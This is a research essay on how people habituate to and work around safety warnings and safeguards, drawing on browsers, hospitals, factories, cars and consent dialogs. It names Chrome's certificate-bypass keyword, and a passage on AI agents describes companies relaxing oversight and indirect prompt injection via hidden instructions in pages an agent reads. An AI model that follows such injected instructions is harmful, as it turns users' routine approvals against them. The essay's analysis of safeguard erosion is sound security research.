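*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Unencrypted connections are now rare enough for Chrome to warn about them. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). Previously, it had only labelled such sites "Not Secure", but people often overlooked the label, and it appeared too late to prevent the connection.

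Google designed these warnings to be infrequent. A warning for every unencrypted page would interrupt about one page load in 50, so Chrome does not repeat the warning for sites the user visits regularly. It also exempts private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, where encryption is hard to set up and attacks are less likely. In a trial, half of users saw less than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. By comparison, the students in the app-store experiment saw four or five every weekday.

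The new warning is technically always correct, because the connection is unencrypted. But attackers interfere with very few such connections, so people who proceed will nearly always find that nothing bad happens. They may learn to disbelieve the warning, much as earlier users did with certificate warnings. Thompson and colleagues report how often people see the warning, but not how often they click through it.

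### Doctors and drug alerts

Doctors also get frequent warnings from software. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the system may warn of an allergy, a wrong dose or a clash with another drug, and the doctor can usually override the alert. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts.

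Many of these overrides are correct. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 53%. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts, where a doctor may know that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, but only 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Doctors who assumed from the allergy alerts that the system was usually wrong would have been badly mistaken about the kidney alerts.

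*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians to look for the causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received more of them per visit, and when more of them were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although habituation would predict a decline. Ignoring repeats may be sensible, because a doctor who has already considered a reminder learns nothing from seeing it again. The study was observational, so patients who trigger many reminders may also differ in ways that make the reminders less useful.

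### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but heeding them can still make sense because the possible loss is so large. If sheltering takes 30 minutes and has a one in 10,000 chance of saving someone's life, then by Herley's rule it is worthwhile for anyone who values their life at more than 10,000 times 30 minutes, or about seven months of time.

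People may not reason this way, and the evidence on what they do is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, after allowing for other differences. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when that share was one standard deviation higher, a measure of the typical variation between areas. This is the strongest evidence here that false alarms do serious harm, but the study measured casualties and did not record whether individuals took shelter.

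Surveys of self-reported behavior have produced conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found no such relationship. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to say they took shelter.

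In both surveys, people's estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the real rate in their county. This is a problem for the cry wolf theory, because people are unlikely to lose faith in a warning system over errors they haven't noticed. Perhaps they respond to a vaguer impression that the sirens never signal real danger, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in other ways, such as the quality of their shelters.

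In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost, and gave some groups advice that was wrong more often. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Telling participants the probability of frost improved both compliance and decisions. So a cry wolf effect probably exists, but modest gains in accuracy may do little to reverse it.

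### Would better accuracy restore compliance?

Disbelief should depend on how often a warning has been wrong, while habituation should depend on how often it has appeared. The two effects are hard to separate in practice because a safeguard that is often wrong usually appears often too. If the browser in the first example removed nine-tenths of its false alarms, the chance that a warning was real would rise from 0.1% to about 1%, and the loss needed to justify reading it would fall from 5.6 hours to 33 minutes. But people would also see about a tenth as many warnings, so they would probably pay more attention to each one even if they didn't know that accuracy had improved.

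An experimenter could separate the causes by showing two groups the same number of warnings and varying only the share that are real. If the group with more real warnings heeds them more, people are responding to accuracy. If compliance falls equally in both groups, habituation is more likely, or perhaps boredom. In the app-store experiment, varying the warning's appearance prevented much of the decline, so better accuracy alone would probably not have prevented all of it.

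Making a warning more accurate also helps only if people notice the improvement. Someone who dismisses the warning in a second and a half won't, and an intercepted connection may leave no visible sign that the warning was right. People who stopped believing a warning years ago could therefore keep ignoring it long after it has become reliable.

People may also judge an accurate warning by the record of a similar-looking inaccurate one. Some participants in the survey by Almuhimedi and colleagues dismissed the malware warning as probably just a certificate problem. Both warnings were mostly red at the time, so Google gave the certificate warning a yellow-orange background to help people tell them apart.

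## How workarounds become routine and spread

People can also learn to bypass a safeguard from someone else. If a colleague shows a new employee how to skip a warning, the newcomer may skip it without ever reading it, before habituation or false alarms could affect them. As careful employees leave and new ones learn the shortcut, compliance across a company can fall even though no one has become more careless.

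Typically, someone in a hurry finds a way past a safeguard, and nothing bad happens. They use the workaround again, then make it permanent or show it to a colleague. Eventually the group regards it as the normal way to do the job. Researchers have mostly studied one or two of these stages at a time. Public code and old forum posts document much of the sequence for one workaround in Chrome.

### Chrome's hidden keyword

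Some of Chrome's certificate warnings have no link to proceed. This can happen when a site's certificate fails a check and its owner has turned on HSTS (HTTP Strict Transport Security), a setting that makes browsers accept only properly secured connections. A user can still get through by typing `thisisunsafe` while viewing the warning, although the page has no text box and shows nothing as they type.

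Google builds Chrome from an open-source project called Chromium, so anyone can read how the keyword works. It first appeared in August 2014, in a Chromium code change titled *Move the security interstitials into a single folder* (interstitials are full-page warnings). A script on the warning page compares each key press with the next letter of the word, which was then `danger`. After a wrong letter, the user has to start the word again. Typing the last correct letter has the same effect as clicking the link to proceed. The change mainly reorganized files, and the developers did not explain why they had added the keyword.

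Two months later, the keyword's makers called it "an undocumented workaround" in a code comment in Chromium's *Implementation of the full clock interstitial*, and disabled it on the warning about a wrongly set computer clock. The keyword is a borderline case because its makers built it in, as they would an override, but did not mean ordinary users to rely on it.

| Date of change | New keyword | Reason the developers gave |
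|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | `danger` | none |
| 10 November 2015 | `badidea` | none |
| 3 January 2018 | `thisisnotsafe` | blogs and social media had spread the old one |
| 10 January 2018 | `thisisunsafe` | the same |

Adrienne Porter Felt, one of the two researchers behind the study of 25 million browser warnings, made the 2015 change. Felt gave no reason in *Change the interstitial bypass keyword* (2015), and a colleague approved the new word within 14 minutes. Helme explains in *Bypassing HSTS or HPKP in Chrome is a badidea* that people had been recommending `danger` on forums to get rid of annoying warnings. Soon after the change, someone filed a bug report complaining that the keyword had stopped working, so at least one person had evidently come to regard it as an ordinary feature.

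The replacement, `badidea`, spread too. Helme, a security researcher, decided to write about it after seeing prominent Twitter accounts share it and get many retweets. Lawrence (2017), in *Change the interstitial bypass keyword*, then proposed a new word "to help prevent misuse", noting that `badidea` was two years old and increasingly well known. A week later, in Chromium's *Rotate the interstitial bypass keyword*, he replaced the new word with `thisisunsafe` and wrote it into the code in Base64, a standard encoding that makes text unreadable at a glance but that anyone can reverse in seconds. He also added a comment telling developers that certificate errors are serious and that there are safer ways to test a site.

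Chrome's keyword for bypassing certificate warnings still became public. In a discussion where users had asked Mozilla to copy the feature in Firefox, one of them posted Chrome's new keyword. Boots found the keyword through an internet search after a new Mac showed a certificate warning with no link to proceed, and published it in *THIS IS UNSAFE (and a Bad Idea)*. A colleague contributed the older `badidea`. Authentic8, a company that sells a browser for online investigations, now gives step-by-step instructions on its help pages, though it still describes the keyword as undocumented. When Countz (2025) traced the keyword's history in *Chrome's SSL Bypass Cheatcode*, `thisisunsafe` was still in the latest version of Chromium, more than seven years after the last change.

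These sources show that knowledge of the keyword spread, but not how many people typed it. Each change of keyword must have stopped some users, at least until they searched for the new one, but it did not address why they wanted to bypass the warning. Many were web developers, whose test servers often lack valid certificates. If a company applies HSTS to its whole domain, its developers cannot click through warnings on their own test sites.

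Helme thinks Chrome should remove the keyword, because HSTS exists to stop people from clicking through warnings they don't understand and the keyword only replaces two clicks with seven keystrokes. He suggests that developers instead put test sites on a separate domain, issue their own certificates, or start Chrome with a flag that makes it accept only particular faulty certificates. These alternatives all take more setting up, which probably explains why people preferred the keyword.

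Someone who types a secret 12-letter word to get past a browser warning has noticed the warning, and may be right to ignore it if the site is their own test server. But the same word works on a bank's site over a café's Wi-Fi, and a developer who types it every day at work may be quicker to use it there.

### The compliance budget

Employees may look for workarounds because they have lost patience with security in general. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The researchers concluded that people weigh the burden of complying against the benefits to themselves, and comply only up to a limit, called the compliance budget. They advise employers to use this budget for the rules that matter most.

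Suppose an employee will put up with about ten minutes of security chores a day. Logging in to various systems takes six minutes and a slow encrypted connection takes three. A new rule then requires a two-minute check before sending files to customers. The check may be well worth two minutes, but the employee has only one left and skips it. In his argument about rational users, Herley weighs each piece of advice separately, but if employees have a budget, their response to one rule depends on all the others.

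The compliance budget also leads to different predictions from habituation. An employee could exceed the budget on the first day of a new rule, without any repeated exposure. Compliance should recover quickly if the employer removes some other burden, even if the neglected rule looks the same. Interviews with 17 people can suggest that such a limit exists, but they cannot measure it or test these predictions.

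### Shadow security

Employees who find a security rule unworkable sometimes replace it with their own measures. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in the United States and Britain. All of them knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. But many did so in their own way, out of sight of the company's security staff. The researchers call these measures shadow security.

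The interviewees mostly wanted to get their work done. Following the rules would have slowed 47 of them down, and 53 said security measures had blocked their work at some point. Thirteen described people using a colleague's account because getting their own took too long. One new team member used other people's logins for about four months, and was about to leave by the time he received access to the systems he needed.

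One employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, admitting that this wasn't perfect. Deleting the files is better than leaving them on the stick, but losing the stick before then would expose them, and people can often recover deleted files. Kirlappos and colleagues worry that measures like this give employees a false sense of security.

Colleagues also teach each other workarounds. When the company's filters blocked an attachment, one employee asked the sender to change the file's extension, which the employee called "the first trick that was taught to me". Fifty-seven interviewees, nearly half, said they worked out what security messages meant by talking with their manager or colleagues, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that teams can develop their own "micro-cultures", in which insecure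 behaviour becomes common practice.

Good habits spread in the same way. Twenty interviewees said that colleagues' actions encouraged them to behave securely. One worked with someone who turned unlocked screens upside down, so the team got used to locking their screens.

The interviewees were among the first 120 people to answer a notice in the company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. The researchers also interviewed them only once. Their accounts explain how workarounds start and who passes them on, but they don't show whether the company's compliance was falling.

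### When nothing bad happens

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how a group comes to accept departures from its own rules. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where rubber seals should have contained it. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, and there was evidence that cold made the problem worse. But those flights had succeeded, so managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk.

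A run of successes is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had a 3% chance of disaster, a risk few people would accept on an airliner, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be 0.97^24, or about 48%. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who has skipped a check 24 times without trouble.

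This differs from deciding that a warning is usually false. A fire alarm that has rung 20 times without a fire is a poor detector, whereas a damaged seal on a shuttle that lands safely is a real fault that has not yet caused a disaster. In both cases, people disregard a warning and nothing happens, so they may struggle to tell which situation they are in.

In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI agents. He argues that companies should treat everything a language model produces as unreliable and check it before anything acts on it, but that they increasingly let models take consequential actions. Most of these actions go well, so companies relax human oversight or drop it. Rehberger thinks this happens through "temporary" shortcuts that gradually become the baseline. A developer who turns on bypass mode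 for one urgent job and never turns it off would be an example.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) shares the concern and doubts that anyone will act until an attack causes serious economic harm. The comparison with Challenger is plausible, but Rehberger supports it with examples, not measurements of how oversight has changed. Models have also become more capable, so a company that checks their work less than it did two years ago may be responding partly to better performance. Whether it has relaxed too much depends on how often the agent still does serious damage, and a few months without an accident is too short a period to show that rate.

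### Copied barcodes in hospitals

Hospitals have measured workarounds more closely. Many use barcodes to prevent nurses from giving patients the wrong drug. The nurse scans the drug and then the patient's wristband, and the system raises an alert if the two don't match the prescription. The nurse can override the alert but has to record a reason.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings and examined a month of override records from four of the hospitals. The records covered about 308,000 doses. Nurses had overridden the drug check for 10.3% of these doses and the patient check in 4.2% of cases.

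Most of these overrides followed scanning problems, and few were acts of defiance. In about three-quarters of the drug overrides, the nurse reported that the barcode would not scan, without giving a more specific cause. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. About 60% of the patient overrides involved a missing or unreadable wristband. Patients had chewed, soaked or removed them.

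Koppel and colleagues also identified 15 types of workaround, with 31 likely causes. Some nurses printed spare copies of patients' barcodes and stuck them on carts, doorframes or supply cupboards, or wore several on their sleeves, so they could scan a barcode without going to the patient. This helped when a computer cart was too big to fit into the room or when nurses didn't want to wake someone. But a nurse who scans the wrong copy may give a drug to the wrong person, which is the mistake the system is meant to prevent.

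Copied barcodes also make the records misleading. The system records an override and the reason for it, but it registers a scan of a copy on the doorframe as a normal scan of the patient. A hospital that made overrides harder without repairing its scanners might see its override rate fall because more nurses were using copies.

More recent figures suggest that the problem persists. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a Norwegian study by Mulac and colleagues, who watched 44 nurses give 884 drugs to 213 patients. The nurses departed from the hospital's barcode policy in more than half of observations. This rate is not comparable with the American override rate, because the Norwegian researchers counted any departure from policy. Neither study followed the same wards long enough to show a workaround spreading.

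### Guards on factory machines

Many factory machines have an interlocked guard, a door or cover with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens it. Workers can defeat the guard by fitting a spare part that keeps the switch in its closed position. The machine then runs with the door open, so workers can see faults more easily but are much more likely to lose a finger.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a survey by Germany's statutory accident insurers. Between 2020 and 2022, 839 people answered, most of them workplace safety professionals. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines. This included 17.2% where workers defeated the safeguard for particular tasks and restored it afterwards, and 10% where they left it defeated permanently, which also endangers anyone who doesn't know about it. The survey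 does not show how many of the permanent cases began as temporary ones.

The workers usually had a practical reason. Of the respondents, 63% named finding and clearing faults among the tasks that most often led people to defeat safeguards, and about half named setting up or repairing machines. Workers also seem to defeat safeguards more often when the safeguards get in their way. About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 15% said the same of less obstructive devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam.

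Some workers learned the practice from people who should have prevented it. Just over half of the respondents knew of a superior who had been aware of a defeated safeguard, and 21% had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat one. Several reported that the manufacturer's fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine had arrived with the spare part.

| | Managers tolerated it | Managers did not tolerate it |
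|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident as a result | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV concludes from these figures that managers have a huge influence. Managers probably have some influence, but the comparison does not separate it from other effects of company size. Small companies were more likely both to tolerate the practice and to have defeated machines, and they may also have older equipment or fewer safety staff. The figures are also estimates by people who chose to answer a survey about defeated safeguards.

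Workarounds don't always become more common. In the new survey, 57% of respondents thought that workers bypassed safeguards on fewer machines than ten years earlier, and only 19% thought they did so on more. About 1,000 experts had estimated for an earlier DGUV report, from 2006, that safeguards were bypassed on at least 37% of machines. But that research focused on metalworking, and the new survey's figure for the wood and metal industries was 39.6%. The apparent decline may therefore come from including industries where bypassing was always rarer.

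### Drivers who nudge the wheel

Drivers of partly automated cars seem to discover a workaround without anyone teaching them. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and hold the wheel. In the 2020 Model 3, a sensor measures turning force on the wheel to check that the driver is holding it. If it detects no force, the screen displays a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts beeping, usually within about 15 seconds. Eventually it slows down and disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip, which researchers call a lockout.

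In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave 14 people a car with Autopilot for a month. None of the drivers had used such a system before. The researchers recorded 12,161 miles of driving with Autopilot and 3,858 reminders.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first, silent stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
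| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers triggered 26% more silent reminders but 64% fewer that escalated beyond the silent stage. They had apparently learned how long they could ignore the road before the reminders became unpleasant. Around a silent reminder, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and the share they spent on phones, food and other distractions rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped.

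Drivers using partial automation usually silenced the attention alert with a nudge of the wheel, and in about 3% of cases they used a knee or another part of the body. IIHS president David Harkey said the system trains people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", as quoted in The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024).

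Drivers kept responding to the reminder, so this isn't erosion in the simplest sense. Those whose hands were off the wheel put one back after 2.8 seconds on average in both the first week and the last. But they paid less attention to the road, which the reminder is meant to prevent. A carmaker that recorded only whether drivers responded would have missed this.

The reminders may also have lost credibility in the first week, when four-fifths of them went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. The sensor doesn't register a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it. Those drivers had to turn the wheel slightly rather than pay more attention, so the reminders may have inadvertently taught them the workaround.

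It is unclear how much the reminders contributed to the distraction, because the study had no group driving without them. People may just have come to trust the automation. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study of a similar Volvo system. After a month, people seemed disengaged from driving over twice as often as they had at the start.

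The threat of a lockout seems to have changed behaviour. Lockouts became rarer each week, and the driver responsible for 12 of the 16 lockouts began responding to them faster. But with so few drivers, this is only suggestive. Mueller and colleagues think earlier and faster escalation might leave less time for distraction, but they have not yet tested this.

### Attacks that use the habit

Attackers can exploit habits that people have learned from using legitimate software. Many companies require employees to enter a password and then approve the login on their phone. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger the approval request repeatedly, hoping that the employee will eventually accept one. Some employees accept out of habit, and others do so to make the requests stop.

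Repeated requests can succeed even against people who are nearly always careful. If someone has a 1% chance of approving a given false request, and each decision is independent, their chance of approving at least one of 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A successful attack of this kind therefore does not prove that earlier approvals had made the victim less careful. But if months of routine approvals had raised the chance per request from 1% to 3%, the attacker's chance of success over 50 requests would rise to about 78%.

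Fake verification pages exploit a different routine. Websites often make visitors prove they are human by ticking a box or picking out pictures, and most people do this without thinking. Criminals imitate these pages and add a step that gets the visitor to run harmful software on their own computer. The victim hasn't dismissed a warning, and may even think they are completing a security check. Habit probably helps the attack succeed, but it also works because many people don't know what the extra step does.

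Rehberger expects attackers to exploit lax oversight of AI agents in a similar way. They can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. If the agent follows those instructions and asks for permission to act, a user who approves every request will allow the attack.

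## Whether ignoring one safeguard weakens others

A fake verification page works partly because it looks like a real one, so a habit learned on one screen can apparently carry over to another. If habits also carry over between different kinds of safeguards, someone who clicks through one kind of warning may become less likely to heed another, even one they have never seen before.

One possible cause is generalization of habituation, in which people who have habituated to one stimulus also respond weakly to a new one that resembles it. They would barely look at a new warning because it looks like the old one. Alternatively, people who bypass safeguards all day might lose respect for safeguards in general, so they would notice a new warning but ignore it, whatever it looked like. Experiments give reasonable support to carry-over between things that look alike, but the case for a general loss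 of respect is much weaker.

### Trained by licence agreements

*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested how the wording and look of a consent dialog affect people's answers. The researchers showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a dialog, which differed in three features. Polite requests and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary got less consent, although findings in social psychology had suggested the opposite. People were more likely to accept the more the dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the legal text that software makers ask people to accept before using a program. The researchers also recorded how quickly people answered and whether they opened the online help, to help distinguish considered answers from automatic ones.

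Böhme and Köpsell concluded that people seemed to have become habituated to dialogs that demand acceptance, "presumably" because licence agreements are everywhere. They added that this automatic response "seems to spill over" from licence agreements to more important matters, such as online safety and privacy. The result is striking because the people they studied used a privacy tool and so probably cared about privacy more than most.

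But the experiment varied the dialog, not people's past experience. Nearly everyone who uses a computer has accepted licence agreements, so the experiment had no comparison group without that experience. People may also have accepted the licence-like versions because accepting looked compulsory. Someone who thinks the program won't run otherwise has made a decision, perhaps a mistaken one, and may still be paying attention.

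Later work sometimes omits the 2010 study's caution. For example, *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) cites the study when stating, without qualification, that users have habituated to "click away" consent dialogs.

In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) asked 228 people to review eight invented news sites, each with a slightly different cookie request. Most people agreed to every request, even though the text offered them nothing in return for being tracked. On average, they rated how much they had thought about each decision at 21 out of 100. They may have learned to agree on other sites, since these were new to them, or they may just not mind being tracked. As with Office A in the invented example, agreement was high from the start, so the rate doesn't show what caused it.

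If agreeing was a habit, it was fairly easy to change. In a second experiment with 255 people, Graßl and colleagues preselected the privacy-friendly answer on some requests and made agreeing take more effort on others. Both changes led more people to refuse. Perhaps people had learned to choose whatever dismissed the request fastest, rather than to agree.

*The security cost of cheap user interaction* (Böhme, 2011) postulates but does not show that every false alarm or unnecessary prompt imposes a negative externality on everyone else who needs the user's attention. A company that adds a needless prompt would then be using up attention that another company's warning depends on. This could be true even if people learn nothing from the prompts, because attention is limited, much like the compliance budget. In that case, people should recover once the prompts stop. Lasting harm to other safeguards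 requires another mechanism, such as habituation that generalizes to them.

### Fourteen notifications and a warning

Researchers had usually noticed only by chance that people confuse one warning with another. In a 2008 laboratory study of phishing warnings, for example, some participants ignored a warning because they mistook it for one they had seen before. Vance, Eargle and colleagues set out to test this carry-over between warnings directly in a 2019 conference paper, *The Fog of Warnings*, which has the same main title as their 2025 journal article.

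The researchers recruited 600 people online for a task of about five minutes. Participants looked at web pages and decided whether each picture of Batman was a photograph or an animation. They had ten seconds per picture, and each mistake appeared to cost them five cents of a 50-cent bonus. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. The researchers modelled this box on the one Firefox displays when a website asks for the user's location.

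Some participants saw a fake security warning in place of the score after their first picture, before they had seen any score boxes. Others saw it after their fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 boxes. The task ended as soon as a participant responded to the warning.

The researchers told participants that the pages came from random outside websites and carried the usual risks, but the pages were actually screenshots. The deception seems to have worked. One participant, a software engineer with a background in cybersecurity, admitted being fooled.

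Each participant saw one of four warnings, or a picture of a duck that served as a check. Two of the warnings, a request to share the user's location and a request to install a browser add-on, looked much like the score box. The other two looked quite different. One asked whether to save a program, and the other whether to open a spreadsheet containing macros, small programs that criminals often use to spread malware. Participants were randomly assigned to ten groups of about 60 people.

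The paper reports odds, which are easy to misread. When the location request came first, the odds of clicking through were 0.33, or about one person clicking through for every three who didn't. That is a probability of 0.33 ÷ 1.33, or 25%. After 14 score boxes, the odds were 2.60 times higher, at 0.86, which is a probability of 0.86 ÷ 1.86, or 46%. The clickthrough rate therefore rose by 21 percentage points and did not quite double. The same conversion gives these figures for all four warnings:

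| Warning | Looked like the score box? | Clickthrough, shown first | Clickthrough, after 14 boxes | Change in odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | very much | 25% | 46% | × 2.60 (1.20 to 5.62) |
| Install add-on | fairly | 25% | 39% | × 1.95 (0.89 to 4.24) |
| Open macros | no | 13% | 8% | × 0.59 (0.18 to 1.92) |
| Save program | no | 3% | 3% | × 1.00 (0.14 to 7.34) |

The result for the location request is fairly good evidence of carry-over, though the size of the effect is uncertain. If the starting rate was 25%, the interval is consistent with a later rate of 28% to 65%. The result for the add-on is weaker. It is statistically significant at the usual threshold only under a one-sided test, and its interval is consistent with no change.

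The experiment detected no rise for the two warnings that looked different, but there may have been one. For the macro warning, the interval allows a rise from 13% to 22%. An 80% chance of detecting a rise that big would require about 275 people per group, and this experiment had 60. So few people agreed to save the program, regardless of when they saw the warning, that the experiment provides very little evidence about that warning.

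It is also uncertain whether resemblance made the difference. Two-sided tests based on the published intervals can compare the effect on the location request with the effects on the dissimilar warnings. The p-value is about 0.04 for the comparison with the macro warning, but about 0.4 for the comparison with the program warning. The four warnings also asked about different things. Sharing a location may seem fairly harmless, while an offer to save a program while people are sorting Batman pictures is odd enough to put them on their guard. A cleaner experiment would present the same request in two designs, one like the score box and one unlike it.

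### What the duck rules out

People might have clicked through more warnings later in the task because they were tired or rushing. To check, the researchers showed some participants a large yellow duck instead of a warning, again after either the first or the fifteenth picture. The duck, like the one-off screenshots in the 2020 scanner study, looked nothing like what people had been seeing, so habituation alone should not have changed their response to it.

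Participants took about as long to respond to the duck after 15 pictures as after one, and did not move the mouse significantly faster. With the warnings, they moved the mouse about 37% faster on average after dismissing 14 boxes. According to the fitted model, they also answered the location request in about 3.1 seconds instead of 4.2, and the add-on request about 0.7 seconds sooner.

The duck makes general tiredness an unlikely explanation for the faster responses, but the test was not very precise. The model's best estimate is that people responded to the duck about 0.2 seconds sooner late in the task, and the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.6 seconds. Because the duck posed no security decision, the test could detect a general speed-up but not a greater willingness to take risks.

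The researchers acknowledge that participants may instead have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. Practice would help most with a box that looks like the earlier ones, so it could produce much the same pattern as lost attention. In a survey afterwards, people who saw the add-on request late in the task were much more likely not to remember it than people who saw either of the dissimilar warnings at the same point. This fits lost attention better than practice alone.

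Carry-over may also extend beyond close lookalikes. People answered the program warning about half a second sooner after 14 score boxes. The paper treats this as no difference, although its p-value of 0.021 would normally count as statistically significant. Responses to the macro warning did not speed up. So a different appearance may offer good, but probably not complete, protection.

### Different looks and different actions

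*The Fog of Warnings* (*MIS Quarterly*, 2025) reports two field experiments and one fMRI experiment. It concludes that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, and that designers can reduce this by making warnings look different or require a different response. The field experiments are a useful addition because people don't usually encounter security warnings during a five-minute task under time pressure.

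The article describes the process as unconscious, so it may affect even people who can tell a warning from a notification when they think about it. If so, training employees to recognise real warnings might do little good, because they could still dismiss one without thinking.

Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, explain why requiring a different action might help. People learn sequences of actions as well as appearances. With most notifications, a box appears and they click to dismiss it. If a warning makes them drag a slider instead, the familiar sequence no longer works, and they may stop to think. But people can learn to drag sliders too. In the 2019 replication by Busse and colleagues, making people move the cursor across the text helped less after 20 pop-ups than after one, so an unusual action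 probably works best if people rarely have to perform it.

A new warning design doesn't undo habituation to the old one either. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and Wogalter in which people habituated to a standard warning, became more alert when a new design appeared, and returned to their habituated response when the standard warning came back.

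### Graffiti, litter and respect for rules

None of this shows that people lose respect for safeguards in general, because the score boxes in the Batman task were not safeguards and dismissing them broke no rule. The best-known experiments on whether rule-breaking spreads were carried out on streets.

*The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008) reports six field experiments on whether seeing that others have broken one rule makes people more likely to break a different one. The experiments tested the broken windows theory, which holds that visible disorder, such as graffiti and litter, encourages more disorder and petty crime.

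The first experiment took place in an alley in the Dutch city of Groningen where people parked their bicycles. A sign prohibited graffiti. The researchers hung a flyer on each handlebar, and there was no bin nearby. 25 of 77 people dropped the flyer or hung it on someone else's bicycle when the walls were clean, compared with 53 of 77 when graffiti covered the walls.

In the second experiment, a temporary fence blocked the usual entrance to a car park, except for a narrow gap. One sign told people not to go through and to take a 200-metre detour instead. Another told them not to lock bicycles to the fence. When four bicycles stood nearby but were not locked to the fence, 12 of 44 people or groups squeezed through the gap. When the bicycles were locked to the fence, 40 of 49 squeezed through.

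The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported the results of the other experiments.

| Rule that others had kept or broken | Rule that people could then break | Broke it when others had kept theirs | Broke it when others had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graffiti | No littering | 33% | 69% |
| No bicycles locked to the fence | No entry through the gap | 27% | 82% |
| Return shopping carts | No littering | 30% | 58% |
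| No fireworks | No littering | 52% | 80% |
| No littering | No stealing (a visible five-euro note in an envelope) | 13% | 25% |
| No graffiti | No stealing (the same envelope) | 13% | 27% |

Keizer and colleagues explain these results through competing goals. People want to behave appropriately, but they also want to enjoy themselves, avoid effort and gain things. Signs that others have ignored a rule weaken the wish to behave appropriately, so the other goals have more influence. People may therefore break a different rule from the one they saw broken. For example, someone who notices graffiti may drop litter or take an envelope.

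There are reasons to be careful with these very large effects. The researchers kept the weather and time of day similar, but they compared people who arrived while the alley was clean with people who arrived while it had graffiti, so other differences between those periods could have affected the results. The hidden observers could presumably see which condition they were recording. At the car park, the locked bicycles may have suggested that the police weren't checking that fence. People might then have squeezed through the gap because they expected no penalty, rather than because they had lost respect for the rules. Keizer and colleagues rule out a similar explanation for the alley, because the police in Groningen generally tolerated littering.

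Other researchers have replicated the work in several European countries, so the result is not limited to the Netherlands. But critics point out that a handful of street corners is a narrow basis for a general theory, and that the original experiments show little about how the effect varies between neighbourhoods.

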